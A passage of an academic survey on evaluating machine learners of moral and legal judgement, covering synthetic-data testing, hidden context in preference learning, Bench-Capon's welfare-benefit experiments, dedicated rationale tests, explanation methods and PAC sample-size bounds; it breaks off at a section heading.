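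A good defence of the experiment is that the network was not given the weighted sum, the choice formula or the distribution. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019), a paper on reconstructing images, uses one program to generate both its training and its test data. It argues that this is not an inverse crime because its method learns only from examples and never uses that program to solve the problem. The same argument applies to the network. The paper adds that in real use the same device might well produce both sets of data. Likewise, a network for real moral choices would be trained and tested on people's choices. Wiedeman and colleagues also found the same trends in an abstract dilemma with sixteen unnamed features and newly generated averages, covariances and skews, so the results do not depend on Danish values or on the characters in the Moral Machine.

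This defence shows that the network was not given the answer in advance, but the answer was still easy for a network to learn. This is because each unit computes a weighted sum, and a single unit with an S-shaped output can represent one judge's choice formula exactly. The abstract dilemma also kept the weighted sum.

Another defence is that a shared generator is fair to all the learners. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) argues that changing the simulation may lower every method's results but should not change their ranking, and the paper confirmed this by varying the amount of blur in its test images. But the ranking has to be checked each time. In Wiedeman and colleagues' experiment, the network reportedly beat the Bayesian model only on the skewed populations.

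### Changing how the judge decides

Keswani and colleagues varied how the simulated judges made decisions, which Wiedeman and colleagues had kept fixed. They always fitted a weighted sum, but some judges used a short decision tree, some let the weight of one feature depend on another, and some used features that the learner could not see. For each set-up they simulated 50 judges and tested the learner on 1,000 new comparisons per judge. Accuracy fell as they added interactions between features or hid more features. For judges that used a tree, accuracy was lower when features could take many values than when they were yes-or-no.

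The study mainly examined active learning, in which an algorithm uses the answers so far to choose the next question. This can save a respondent a great deal of time, but its advantage over random questions shrank or disappeared as the mismatch between the assumed and actual forms of judgement grew. An algorithm that assumes a weighted sum chooses questions suited to learning a weighted sum. The answers may reveal little about a judge who follows a decision tree, so mismatch can make the data less informative as well as worsen the model's fit.

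AllotNet belongs among the matched tests. Its core is eight "experts", each a list of weights for a weighted sum, and Nowak's planted population has eight moral types with linear weights. The choice rules also match. AllotNet turns utilities into probabilities with the softmax formula, which extends Kim and colleagues' formula to more than two options. The generator uses Gumbel-max sampling, which adds a particular kind of random number to each utility and picks the largest total. This is a standard way to draw choices from a softmax. AllotNet also includes a small neural network to correct the weighted sums, but Nowak penalised it heavily and switched it off for the first two of six passes through the data.

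If the moral types that AllotNet infers match the planted ones, this is therefore good evidence that its estimation works when its assumptions are true. With 98 million usable choices and a complicated program, the estimation could fail even then. A match would not show what eight experts would return for a population with five types, twelve types or a continuous range of views, or for judges who refuse to trade one criterion against another. Nowak could test these cases by planting such populations without changing AllotNet.

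### Judges who differ in something unrecorded

A learner may also lack information it needs to tell the judges apart. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is not among the learner's inputs. If a researcher pools many people's answers without recording who gave them, the judge's identity is hidden context.

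They analyse the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice for learning from comparisons of two options. It gives every option a score and computes the probability of choosing one option over another from the difference between their scores, using the same S-shaped formula as Kim and colleagues. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. The model therefore gives information about the grant a low score, although poorer students badly need it.

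More data would not help. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2. If the minority gained only 1, the average would be a loss of 0.6. But if users always choose what they prefer, both populations produce the same data, with 80 per cent of answers against the information, because the comparisons record the direction of each preference but not its strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any method that learns a single score per option from such comparisons will rank average utilities wrongly for some population, even with unlimited data.

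They also prove that if every pair of options is equally common, the Bradley–Terry model instead ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another one. In their synthetic test, the options are numbers between 0 and 1. All judges value an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the judges value an option at twice its number and the other half at nothing. Every option's average utility is therefore its own number, so 1 should rank highest. But its Borda count is 0.55, the same as option 0.45's. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

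Whether this is a mistake depends on what the researcher wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme preferences, which is bad for the students who need the grant but might usefully guard against a fanatical minority. Averaging utilities across people is also a moral position. But if a researcher has planted average utilities and treats the learned scores as estimates of them, a larger sample will not remove the error.

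Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a more general account. If some set of scores fits the true choice probabilities, Bradley–Terry training finds those probabilities, given enough data. Otherwise it finds the closest probabilities the model can express. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also gives the example of a majority cycle, like the one among the child, the nurse and the farmer, which no set of scores can fit.

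"Closest" here means closest on average over pairs of options, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The case sampler therefore matters more when the learner assumes the wrong form. Two researchers could then study the same judges, collect unlimited answers and still obtain different scores because they sampled the pairs differently. When the learner assumes the right form, sampling some pairs more often changes only how quickly it reaches the true probabilities.

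Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way to create a matched test by accident. If a program draws the preferred option in each comparison from a source of good answers and, independently, the rejected option from a source of bad ones, the data always fit the Bradley–Terry model, even if the programmer didn't intend it. This is convenient for training a model, but using such data to test one comes close to an inverse crime.

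Several remedies require richer data or a more flexible model. Siththaranjan and colleagues let the model output a range of utilities for each option, then calculate how much of the variation the recorded features explain. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, half of which raters had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, recorded features explained 89 per cent of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. The method can alert a researcher to hidden context but cannot identify it. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of judge requires rankings of at least three options rather than choices between two.

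*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long people take to answer. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence until the total reaches a boundary, then chooses. Strong preferences tend to produce fast answers, so response time gives some information about strength that the choice alone does not. However, the method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If some people are more cautious than others, their slow answers could be mistaken for weak preferences, which would make caution a new hidden context.

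Nowak cites Siththaranjan and colleagues as a reason for giving AllotNet several experts instead of one score. A gate weights the experts for each participant using recorded information such as language, country, assigned role and average decision time. The gate can separate the moral types only to the extent that this information predicts them. Two participants with identical records receive the same mixture of experts and the same predicted choices, even if their values are opposite.

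## High accuracy without learning the generating rule

A learner can give almost all the right answers without having learned the rule that produced them. The 27-case generator from the treatment example shows how little accuracy a learner can lose by not learning the rule. Its simulated judge gives a weight of 2 to chance of benefit, 1 to waiting time and 0.5 to number of dependants. The table compares four learners, each of which picks the patient who comes out ahead on the factors it uses and guesses if there is a tie.

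| Factors used | Cases in which it has to guess | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, waiting time and dependants | 1 of 27 | 79.1% |
| Benefit and waiting time | 3 of 27 | 78.2% |
| Benefit only | 9 of 27 | 73.3% |
| None | 27 of 27 | 50.0% |

The top score is the noise ceiling, the best that any learner can expect when the judge's own answers are partly random. A learner that ignores dependants scores only 0.9 of a percentage point lower, because dependants decide who comes out ahead only when the patients are equal in both benefit and waiting time. This happens in two of the 27 cases, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). In those two, the full set of weights gives the right answer 62.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a guess. If researchers tested the two learners on separate sets of 1,000 cases, the one that ignores dependants would get the higher score about three times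 in ten.

A learner that ignores dependants would also get many probabilities wrong without losing accuracy. When the first patient would benefit more but has waited less, the judge picks that patient 82, 73 or 62 per cent of the time, depending on who has more dependants. The learner can only predict the average, about 72 per cent, for all three cases. This doesn't lower its accuracy, because the first patient is the more likely choice in each case.

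How much accuracy a learner loses by ignoring a factor therefore depends on how often that factor decides the test cases, which has little to do with its moral importance. When a patient's only advantage is having three young children, the learner with 78.2 per cent accuracy does no better than chance.

### Six conditions for a welfare benefit

The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from law. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), Trevor Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit that pays pensioners' expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital. According to Steging, Renooij and colleagues in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, he wanted to know whether a neural network could predict case outcomes without guidance about the law and, more importantly, whether it would use the right rationale, meaning the conditions that actually determine the outcome. To check this he had to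 know the rationale, so he generated the cases from a rule. A claimant is eligible only if all six of these conditions hold, listed in the order of difficulty he expected.

| Condition | What the network has to learn |
|---|---|
| The claimant is the patient's spouse | A fact that must be true |
| The claimant is not absent from the UK | A fact that must be false |
| The claimant has less than £3,000 in capital | A threshold |
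| The claimant paid at least four of the last five contributions | A count, in any order |
| The claimant is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man | A threshold that depends on another feature |
| The claimant lives less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if an out-patient | A threshold whose direction depends on another feature |

These conditions use 12 features. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to test whether networks could separate the two. He trained networks on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible, and they scored about 99 per cent on new cases of the same kind. He then tested them on cases in which only one condition could fail. When only distance and patient type varied, the networks classified every claim as eligible.

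Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with modern software. They generated new data, trained and tested 50 times. In their ordinary data, they made a sixth of the ineligible claims fail each condition and filled in the other features at random, so most of these claims failed several conditions. In a harder version, which Bench-Capon had also used, each ineligible claim failed exactly one condition.

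They also built two dedicated test sets of 40,000 cases each. In each set, only one condition decides the answer. The first set varied age and gender while the other five conditions always held, and the second did the same for distance and patient type. The table gives the results for networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the inputs and the output).

| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
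|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Networks with two or three hidden layers performed similarly. After training on 2,400 ordinary cases, the three designs scored between 71 and 73 per cent on the single-failure test and between 50 and 53 per cent on the dedicated tests. In the age test, 57.5 per cent of the claims are ineligible, so a program that rejected every claim would have scored higher on it than any of these networks.

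### Why the missing conditions cost so little

In Bench-Capon's ordinary data, ineligible claims failed 4.1 of the six conditions on average, so a program that missed one reason for rejecting a claim would usually find another. He showed that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95 per cent of the cases correctly.

For the replication, one can work out from the published description of the generator how a program would do if it checked the other four conditions and skipped age and distance. It could go wrong only on the third of ineligible claims that were built to fail one of the two skipped conditions, and only if such a claim happened to pass the other four. Random values give at least four paid contributions with probability 6/32, a spouse with probability 1/2, a claimant in the UK with probability 1/2, and sufficiently low capital with probability 0.3:

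6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.014

The program would therefore approve every eligible claim and only about 0.5 per cent of ineligible ones. Its overall accuracy would be 99.8 per cent, as high as that of the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases.

On the single-failure test, the same program would approve a third of the ineligible claims and score 83.3 per cent. The networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases scored between 81 and 83.5 per cent. Those trained on 2,400 did worse and must have approved more than half of the ineligible claims. These networks probably made errors on other conditions too, but Steging and colleagues built dedicated tests for only two conditions.

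The random sampling also gave the networks very few examples from which to learn these two conditions. For a network to learn that age matters, its training set needs ineligible claims that fail on age alone. The generator's description implies the following numbers.

| Training data | Expected claims that fail on age alone | Expected claims that fail on distance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 1.4 | 1.1 |
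| 50,000 ordinary cases | 29 | 22 |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 200 | 200 |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 4,167 | 4,167 |

This would explain why the networks learned more about age and distance from 2,400 redesigned cases than from 50,000 ordinary ones. Adding more ordinary cases did help, but slowly.

Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. Steging and colleagues also tried a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant features. Networks of the same three designs, trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, scored at least 97.7 per cent on both dedicated tests. With only two conditions, an ineligible claim fails either one or both, so a network that misses one failed condition can seldom still reject the claim because of the other.

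With only 2,400 training cases, redesigning the data lowered accuracy on the ordinary test from 99.0 to 96.1 per cent. A developer who chose between the two networks on ordinary accuracy would therefore pick the one whose judgements about distance were no better than guesses. With 50,000 cases, the loss in accuracy almost disappeared.

Even the single-failure test can miss a badly learned condition. Bench-Capon's redesigned training data raised his networks' scores on that test to about 98 per cent, but the networks treated women as pensioners from about 45 and men from about 50. An error of fifteen years lowers the score by only about two percentage points, because only a sixth of the ineligible claims fail on age and most of those claimants are younger than the incorrect thresholds. He saw the error by plotting the network's output against age. In the replication, networks trained on 50,000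 single-failure cases began treating claimants as pensioners at the correct ages.

### Liability without imputability

A network can also miss part of a real rule that has no numerical thresholds. Steging and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their model of Dutch tort law, which has 1,024 possible cases. One condition for a duty to repair damage is that the act can be imputed to the person. For this, the civil code requires the act to result from the person's fault, or from a cause for which they are answerable by law or common opinion.

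Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which covered more than nine in ten of the possible cases, learned the law perfectly or almost perfectly. Networks trained on 500 cases scored between 98 and 99 per cent on ordinary tests and between 97 and 98 per cent on the full set of 1,024. They scored between 91 and 94 per cent on the dedicated test for imputability, but a program that always found a duty to repair would score 87.5 per cent on that test, because the act is imputable in 112 of its 128 cases.

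The network with three hidden layers got the imputable cases right. In the other 16 cases, Steging and colleagues report that it wrongly found a duty to repair 87.5 per cent of the time, but they take this figure from the network's average output, which isn't quite the same as a count of errors. The network's accuracy on the whole test was 91.45 per cent, which implies about 11 errors in the 16 cases, or 68 per cent. On either figure, the network largely ignored imputability.

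The cause is again the rarity of cases that turn on this one condition. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A program with no notion of imputability would score 98.4 per cent on all 1,024 cases and 99.1 per cent on the ordinary tests, in which half of the cases involve a duty. The smaller training set had 250 cases without a duty, so it would have included only about four of the 16. (The paper's formulas swap the names of imputability and unlawfulness, but the sizes of its test sets match the civil code.)

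A better measure than accuracy helps with part of this problem. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices*, recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With "positive" standing for a finding of liability, it is calculated from the numbers of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

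The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no better than chance. For example, in a set of 14,910 real cases from the European Court of Human Rights, a program that always answered "violation" would be right 81.55 per cent of the time but have an MCC of 0. On the imputability test, the model's accuracy is about 91 per cent but its MCC is only about 0.53, because it misclassified 11 of the 16 negative cases.

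But the MCC corrects for imbalanced labels, and the ordinary welfare test had equal numbers of eligible and ineligible claims. An accuracy of 99 per cent on that test corresponds to an MCC of about 0.98. Neither figure shows that the network was guessing about distance, because a summary score can't reveal errors on cases that the test hardly contains.

### Equally accurate learners with different gaps

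Other researchers have used Bench-Capon's benefit to test different kinds of learner. Steging and colleagues report that several scored well but did not all miss the same condition. HeRo, a program that learns rules with exceptions, reached high accuracy with rules that left out contributions. Another method, which let an expert explain why particular claims failed, was also weakest on contributions, but after six explanations its rules were very accurate, apart from a slightly wrong distance threshold. A program that searched for associations between features was particularly weak on distance and patient type.

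Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine which of several rules the learner has adopted. Suppose one system ignores contributions and another ignores distance. Both could score over 99 per cent on ordinary cases, but the first would pay someone who had made no contributions, and the second would pay the wife of an out-patient who lives next door to the hospital. An official comparing their scores would have no reason to prefer either system, although each treats a different group of claimants wrongly.

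Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, trained decision trees on 2,000 ordinary welfare cases and reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. Their own method, based on argument from past cases, did about as well. They print one of its explanations, which mentions the claimant's age, one contribution, marriage to the patient, absence and capital, but not distance or patient type. The explanation looks reasonable, and only a reader who knew the rule would notice the omissions, though a single explanation doesn't prove that the model ignored distance throughout. A thorough evaluation of the rationale was outside the report's scope.

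When several models are about equally accurate, choosing between them requires a criterion other than accuracy. *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem* (2025) proposes a five-stage procedure for this choice, illustrated with money laundering detection. Legal reasoning guides which measures to use and how to translate legal concepts into data. The aim is to find models that perform well and are legally justifiable.

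### How to test a rationale

Steging and colleagues turned their experiments into a method with three steps. First, the researcher measures the learner's accuracy and continues only if it is high enough. Next, someone who knows the domain picks conditions that matter and builds a dedicated test set for each. Finally, the researcher runs the learner on these sets and examines its outputs as well as its scores. The method works for any kind of learner because it needs only the learner's outputs. Steging and colleagues compare it to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time.

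The ordinary test remains necessary because a learner could pass every dedicated test and still have the wrong rule. For example, a program might reject a claim if an odd number of conditions fail and approve it otherwise. It would pass every dedicated test, because at most one condition fails in each case. But it would wrongly approve a claimant who failed two conditions by being neither married to the patient nor in the country. Ordinary cases, in which several conditions usually fail, would expose this error.

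An alternative is to look inside the learner, or at least to check which features influenced its answers. Bench-Capon tried running his network backwards, from a positive answer to the features associated with it. This doesn't work for the distance condition, because a short distance counts for one kind of claim and against another, so its effects cancel out.

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried two modern explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, on the welfare networks. SHAP assigns each feature a share of the credit for an answer, using an idea from game theory for dividing the gains of cooperation. LIME makes small changes to a case, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP correctly indicated a problem. Gender and patient type were not among the twenty most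 influential features, and distance had about as much influence as the irrelevant numbers.

With 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP no longer revealed a problem. It gave distance and patient type a high influence, although the network scored only 64.4 per cent on the distance test. The network used these features, but in the wrong way. Gender still had little influence, as one would expect of a correct rule, since it matters only for claimants between 60 and 64. A list of influential features can therefore look right even when the network has learned the wrong rule. Similarly, a model of moral judgement might be sensitive to consent without treating its absence correctly.

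*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, a later paper by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, added a fourth step, which is to retrain the learner on data designed to fill the gap if it fails a dedicated test. They applied the method to the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had helped to build a model of this right, in which 32 yes-or-no facts determine five issues and the verdict is "violation" only if all five hold. The generated cases are artificial, but the rule is an expert reading of a real legal text.

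A network trained on 5,000 ordinary cases reached an MCC of 0.995 on ordinary tests, but only 0.931 and 0.949 on the dedicated tests for the two most complicated issues. Steging and colleagues then trained a network on the same number of cases, but this time only one issue failed in each case without a violation. This raised the two scores to 0.983 and 0.991. The ordinary score also rose slightly, so improving the rationale did not always reduce accuracy. The advantage was largest for small training sets, and it remained when they replaced some facts with "unknown" or reversed up to about 30 per cent of the facts.

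### When nobody knows the whole rule

Anyone building a dedicated test set has to know that the other conditions hold and what the remaining one requires. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that they had complete knowledge of the rule in these experiments, and that a program written directly from it would have outperformed their networks. There is no such rule for real morality, and if there were, training a network on examples would have little point. This looks like a serious objection, because the method seems to work best when the rule is already known, which is when it is least needed.

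One reply is that the tester needs only part of the rule. It is enough to have one condition that competent people accept, and cases in which nothing else is in doubt. People who disagree about when a doctor may withhold information from a patient may still agree that consent obtained by threats is not valid. They could write pairs of cases in which an adult patient understands and agrees to a safe and useful operation, and which differ only in whether a relative has threatened the patient. A model that gives the same verdict on both cases in a pair has failed to account for the threat.

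Experts may also agree that certain features are irrelevant. A tester could change only a patient's name or eye colour and check that the model's verdict stays the same. This is easier than finding an agreed condition, because the tester doesn't need to know the correct verdict.

With partial knowledge of this kind, we can tell that a model ignores threats, but not whether it draws the line between pressure and threats correctly, because people tend to disagree about cases near that line. Bench-Capon, by contrast, had set the pension age in his invented benefit at 60, so he could tell that his networks were wrong to put it at 45. People also can't write a dedicated test for a condition they haven't thought of. Passing all the available tests is therefore weaker evidence for a moral model than for a model of an invented benefit, but failing one is almost as strong evidence against it.

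The explanation for the networks' high scores probably applies to moral cases better than the rules do. Acts that people condemn often have several faults at once. A typical fraud involves a lie, a loss and a victim who would not have agreed, so a model could recognise frauds by the loss alone and never learn that lying matters. Choosing cases on which people agree may make this worse, since people presumably agree most readily when several considerations support the same verdict. Datasets such as ETHICS, which include only clear cases, could then have the same weakness as the ordinary welfare data. The welfare experiments don't show whether they do, so this would need to be tested.

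The conditions apply less well to moral judgement. In law, a failed condition settles the case, and the other conditions are either satisfied or not. Many moral considerations have to be weighed, so a test dedicated to one consideration has to balance the others. In the 27-case world, the test for dependants consists of the two cases with equal benefit and equal waiting time. The learner that ignores dependants scores 50 per cent on this test against a ceiling of 62.2, a gap of 12 points, compared with less than one point on the ordinary test. If considerations interact, as Kagan argued, a single balanced background is not enough. A tester would have to vary the number of dependants separately for young and old patients, because someone may care about dependants more in one group than in the other.

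Moral judgement also has no court to settle what the conditions are, but one reason the rationale matters in law applies to morality too. Bex and Prakken argue in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors* that a predicted outcome helps a judge in an individual case only if it comes with a legal justification, and that only the justification should count. Much the same seems true of moral advice. Knowing that most people would refuse a request does little to help someone decide whether to refuse it, unless they also learn why.

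### Verdicts and stated reasons

Language models can state reasons, which the networks in the welfare experiments could not. But a model's explanation may not reveal its actual rationale, because the model can give a plausible reason that had no part in producing its verdict. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed checked for this.

Tests that score only answers have the same weakness for language models as for simpler learners. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) generated puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying. Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and so on, and the model must decide whether to believe Alice. Generating new names and statements each time made it less likely that a model had memorised the answers. They tested seven models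 from 2024, all since superseded. GPT-4o-mini, one of the smaller ones, got 54.4 per cent of the simplest puzzles right, barely more than the 52 per cent it would have scored by always answering "yes".

In these simplest puzzles each witness accuses the one before, so the answer is "yes" whenever the number of witnesses is odd. A model could get full marks by counting them, without working out who accuses whom. The researchers also generated puzzles in which several separate chains of accusation lead to the first witness. Counting would give the right answer to only about 51 per cent of these, so a model that relied on it would do much worse on them. But a model that always answered "no" would get 91 per cent of the branching puzzles right and would appear to have learned how to solve them.

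Testers could write cases to check a model's stated moral reasons in a similar way. If a model condemns an operation and gives the lack of consent as its reason, a tester can add valid consent, change nothing else, and ask for a new verdict. If the model still condemns the operation, lack of consent cannot have been its whole reason. If it now approves, consent did affect the verdict, but the model might be reacting to the word "consent" rather than to what the patient understood and wanted. To distinguish these, the tester could describe one patient who signs a consent form under threat and another who agrees freely, without using the word "consent" in the second case.

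## How coverage of the case space limits generalisation

The welfare networks learned about age and distance only when their training data contained enough claims whose outcome depended on those conditions. Coverage means how much of the space of possible cases a data set contains, and which combinations of features it includes. Coverage has several measures, and a data set can score high on one and low on another.

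The simplest way to measure coverage is to count distinct cases. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible cases, so ten features give 1,024, twenty give over a million, and the 32 facts in the model of the right to a fair trial give about 4.3 billion. Each 5,000-case training set for that model contained at most about one in 860,000 of the possible cases. The networks still did very well on ordinary tests, so a tiny share of the possible cases can be enough for high accuracy on such tests.

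A researcher can also measure coverage by counting combinations of features. Ten yes-or-no features form 45 pairs with four settings each, or 180 settings in total, and 120 triples with eight settings each, or 960 in total. Each case shows one setting of every pair and every triple, so a few well-chosen cases can cover all 180 pair settings while making up a very small part of the 1,024 possible cases.

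The range of values in the training cases also limits what a model can learn. Nowak trained part of AllotNet to predict how households fare after receiving aid. In his simulated world, gains are much more likely to last if the aid continues for at least three months. The planning software offers only three, six or twelve months, and a model trained on those durations could not have learned the threshold, because every example would have been on the same side of it. He therefore added simulated aid lasting one or two months, and the model learned the threshold.

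The moral part of AllotNet has narrower coverage than its size suggests. Its 98 million usable choices come from only 81 scenarios, including the six meta-scenarios. The model considers at most eight options in each scenario, so there are at most 648 options, each scored on seven criteria. Even if each criterion could take only three values, there would be 2,187 possible combinations of scores.

Collecting more answers to the same 81 scenarios gives a better estimate of how often people choose each option in them. Answers from new countries or in new languages also show how groups differ. But neither shows what people would choose in a scenario outside the set. A learner that assumes people weigh the criteria and add them together can predict an answer for a new scenario. The 81 scenarios may be plenty for estimating the weights, but they are few for checking whether people actually add the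 criteria together.

### Rules that agree on every sampled case

In the 27-case generator, dependants affect the best answer only in the three cases where the patients are equal in benefit and waiting time. A sample of the other 24 cases would be nearly complete but would include no case in which dependants affect the answer.

Suppose a researcher collects noise-free labels for all 24 cases. The sample contains 89 per cent of the possible cases and 26 of the 27 possible settings of a pair of features. Yet a judge who favours patients with dependants would produce the same labels as one who counts dependants against a patient to the same degree, so the researcher cannot determine even the sign of the weight from these labels.

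Random labels would reveal the sign, because the judge would pick the first patient more often in (1, −1, 1) than in (1, −1, −1). Inconsistent judgements can therefore make up for some missing cases, if the learner correctly assumes how the weights relate to the inconsistency.

Even testing all 27 cases cannot show whether the judge weighs the factors or ranks them in strict priority, with benefit first, because both kinds of judge give the same best answer in every case. Their answers can differ when the differences between patients are graded more finely. In the case (0.1, −1, 0), the first patient has a slightly better chance of benefit and the second has waited much longer. The weighted total is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which favours the second patient, while strict priority favours the first.

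| Possible values of each difference | Possible cases | Cases with opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 27 | None |
| −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 125 | 4 |
| Anything from −1 to 1, equally likely | Unlimited | 13.5% |

With continuous values, exact ties almost never happen, so the priority judge decides almost every case by benefit alone. If a designer records only "more", "equal" or "less", the cases cannot test the important moral question of whether a long wait can outweigh a slightly better chance of benefit. A learner of either kind would then score 100 per cent on noise-free labels.

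### How many cases are enough

Learning theory offers a guarantee if the learner starts from a finite list of candidate rules, H, that includes the true rule. Let |H| be the number of rules in H. The training labels contain no noise, and the learner may choose any rule that fits all of them.

Consider a bad rule, one that gives the wrong answer on more than a share ε of the cases the sampler produces. It fits m independently drawn cases with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). The probability that any bad rule on the list fits them all is then at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

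m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With this many training cases, the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a rule whose error is at most ε. The table sets both ε and δ to 0.05 and uses ten yes-or-no features. The first row covers conjunctions, which are rules that require every condition on a list to hold. A conjunction can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ such rules.

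| What the learner assumes | Rules on the list | Cases that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is a conjunction | 59,049 | 280 |
| The answer depends on at most three features, in any way | At most 30,720 | 267 |
| The answer depends on at most five features, in any way | About 1.1 trillion | 615 |
| Nothing | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 14,256 |

In the last row, the guarantee requires far more cases than the 1,024 that exist, so the sample would contain many repeats. The formula also gives a rather higher number than necessary. About 3,070 random draws would on average include 95 per cent of the cases, and a lookup table would then be right on all of those. But a learner that makes no assumptions has no basis for classifying a case missing from its sample, so the sample has to cover the space. The other learners can manage with a few hundred cases because their assumptions determine their answers on the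 rest.

The guarantee holds only for new cases from the same sampler. In the treatment example, a rule could compare patients by benefit, then by waiting time, and pick the first patient if they are equal on both. This rule is wrong only in (0, 0, −1), so its error is 1 in 27, or 3.7 per cent, which is within the permitted 5 per cent. But if a hospital settled the clear cases itself and sent a committee only those in which the patients are equal in benefit and waiting time but not in dependants, the rule would be wrong in half of the committee's cases. The tort-law networks that largely ignored imputability could satisfy the same guarantee.

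### What the guarantees prove about moral judgement

Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, apply this formula to morality. They start from Francesca Rossi's question of whether anyone could prove that a system based on statistical learning will do nothing morally wrong. They answer that a proof has to be relative to a chosen moral theory, since theories such as Kant's and Mill's often disagree, and to a narrow application. Within those limits, they treat moral learning as finding a function from situations to actions.

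If the function has d weights and each can take k values, then |H| is kᵈ and ln|H| is d × ln k, so the number of cases needed grows only linearly with the number of weights. For the eighteen weights in the Moral Machine model, with ten possible values each, the formula gives a requirement of 889 noise-free answers at the same 5 per cent levels, while a typical visitor answers thirteen cases.

Shaw and colleagues also use the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that if every possible rule is equally likely to be true, no learning algorithm does better than another on average. So guaranteeing a small error requires restricting the list of possible rules. They illustrate this with two learners that fit the same training points perfectly. The one that makes fewer mistakes on other points assigns each situation to the nearest of several typical examples. The illustration's ground truth works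 the same way, so the better learner had the right form from the start.

Shaw and colleagues concede that finding a suitable model and collecting enough samples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand, but their formula does not provide a way to find the right rules. They therefore propose a weaker standard, that a group of learning agents in regular contact should settle on a common moral function. A known theorem guarantees this under certain conditions, but it does not guarantee that the function is correct. Agents that have all missed the same kind of case can agree on the same mistake, though agents from different communities may encounter a wider variety of cases between them.

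Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, allow judges to disagree. They assume there is one correct rule, which they say readers may regard as a useful fiction, and that each judge applies a distorted version of it. In their opening example, three judges each answer three questions about cases with three yes-or-no features. Charlie's answers fit both "yes if the second feature is present" and "yes if the first and second are present", because none of the cases he or the other judges saw had the second feature without the first. The nine answers covered only four of the eight possible cases, and more judges answering about the same four would not distinguish the two rules.

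Their main theorem measures the distance between two rules as the probability that they disagree on a case from the sampler. It assumes that the judges' distorted rules are, on average, closer to the correct rule than to any other by a margin α. The number of judgements that suffices to find exactly the correct rule is then proportional to

ln(|H|/δ) / α²

Without distortion, α is the smallest distance between any two rules on the list, and the number of labels required falls to ln(|H|/δ)/α. If the sampler produces the deciding cases half as often, α halves, so a researcher needs twice as many labels.

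In the full 27-case world, the rule that counts dependants in a patient's favour and the rule that counts them against the patient disagree in two cases, so the distance between them is 0.074. In the sample of 24 cases the distance is zero, so the formula gives no finite number. Zhang and Conitzer rule this out in a footnote by assuming that, for any two distinct rules, the sampler can draw a case on which they disagree. The assumption is mathematically mild, but it is hard for someone collecting moral judgements to check because they need to know which rules to compare.

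Zhang and Conitzer also show that if each judge adds up n features, each with a weight of 1 or −1, a simple method needs roughly n times fewer judgements than the general theorem suggests. This result requires the features to vary independently of one another, which they may not do on a real waiting list. They also prove that researchers need a minimum number of judges even if they know each judge's rule exactly, so asking a few people about every possible case can't make up for having too few judges.

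### A principle from four cases

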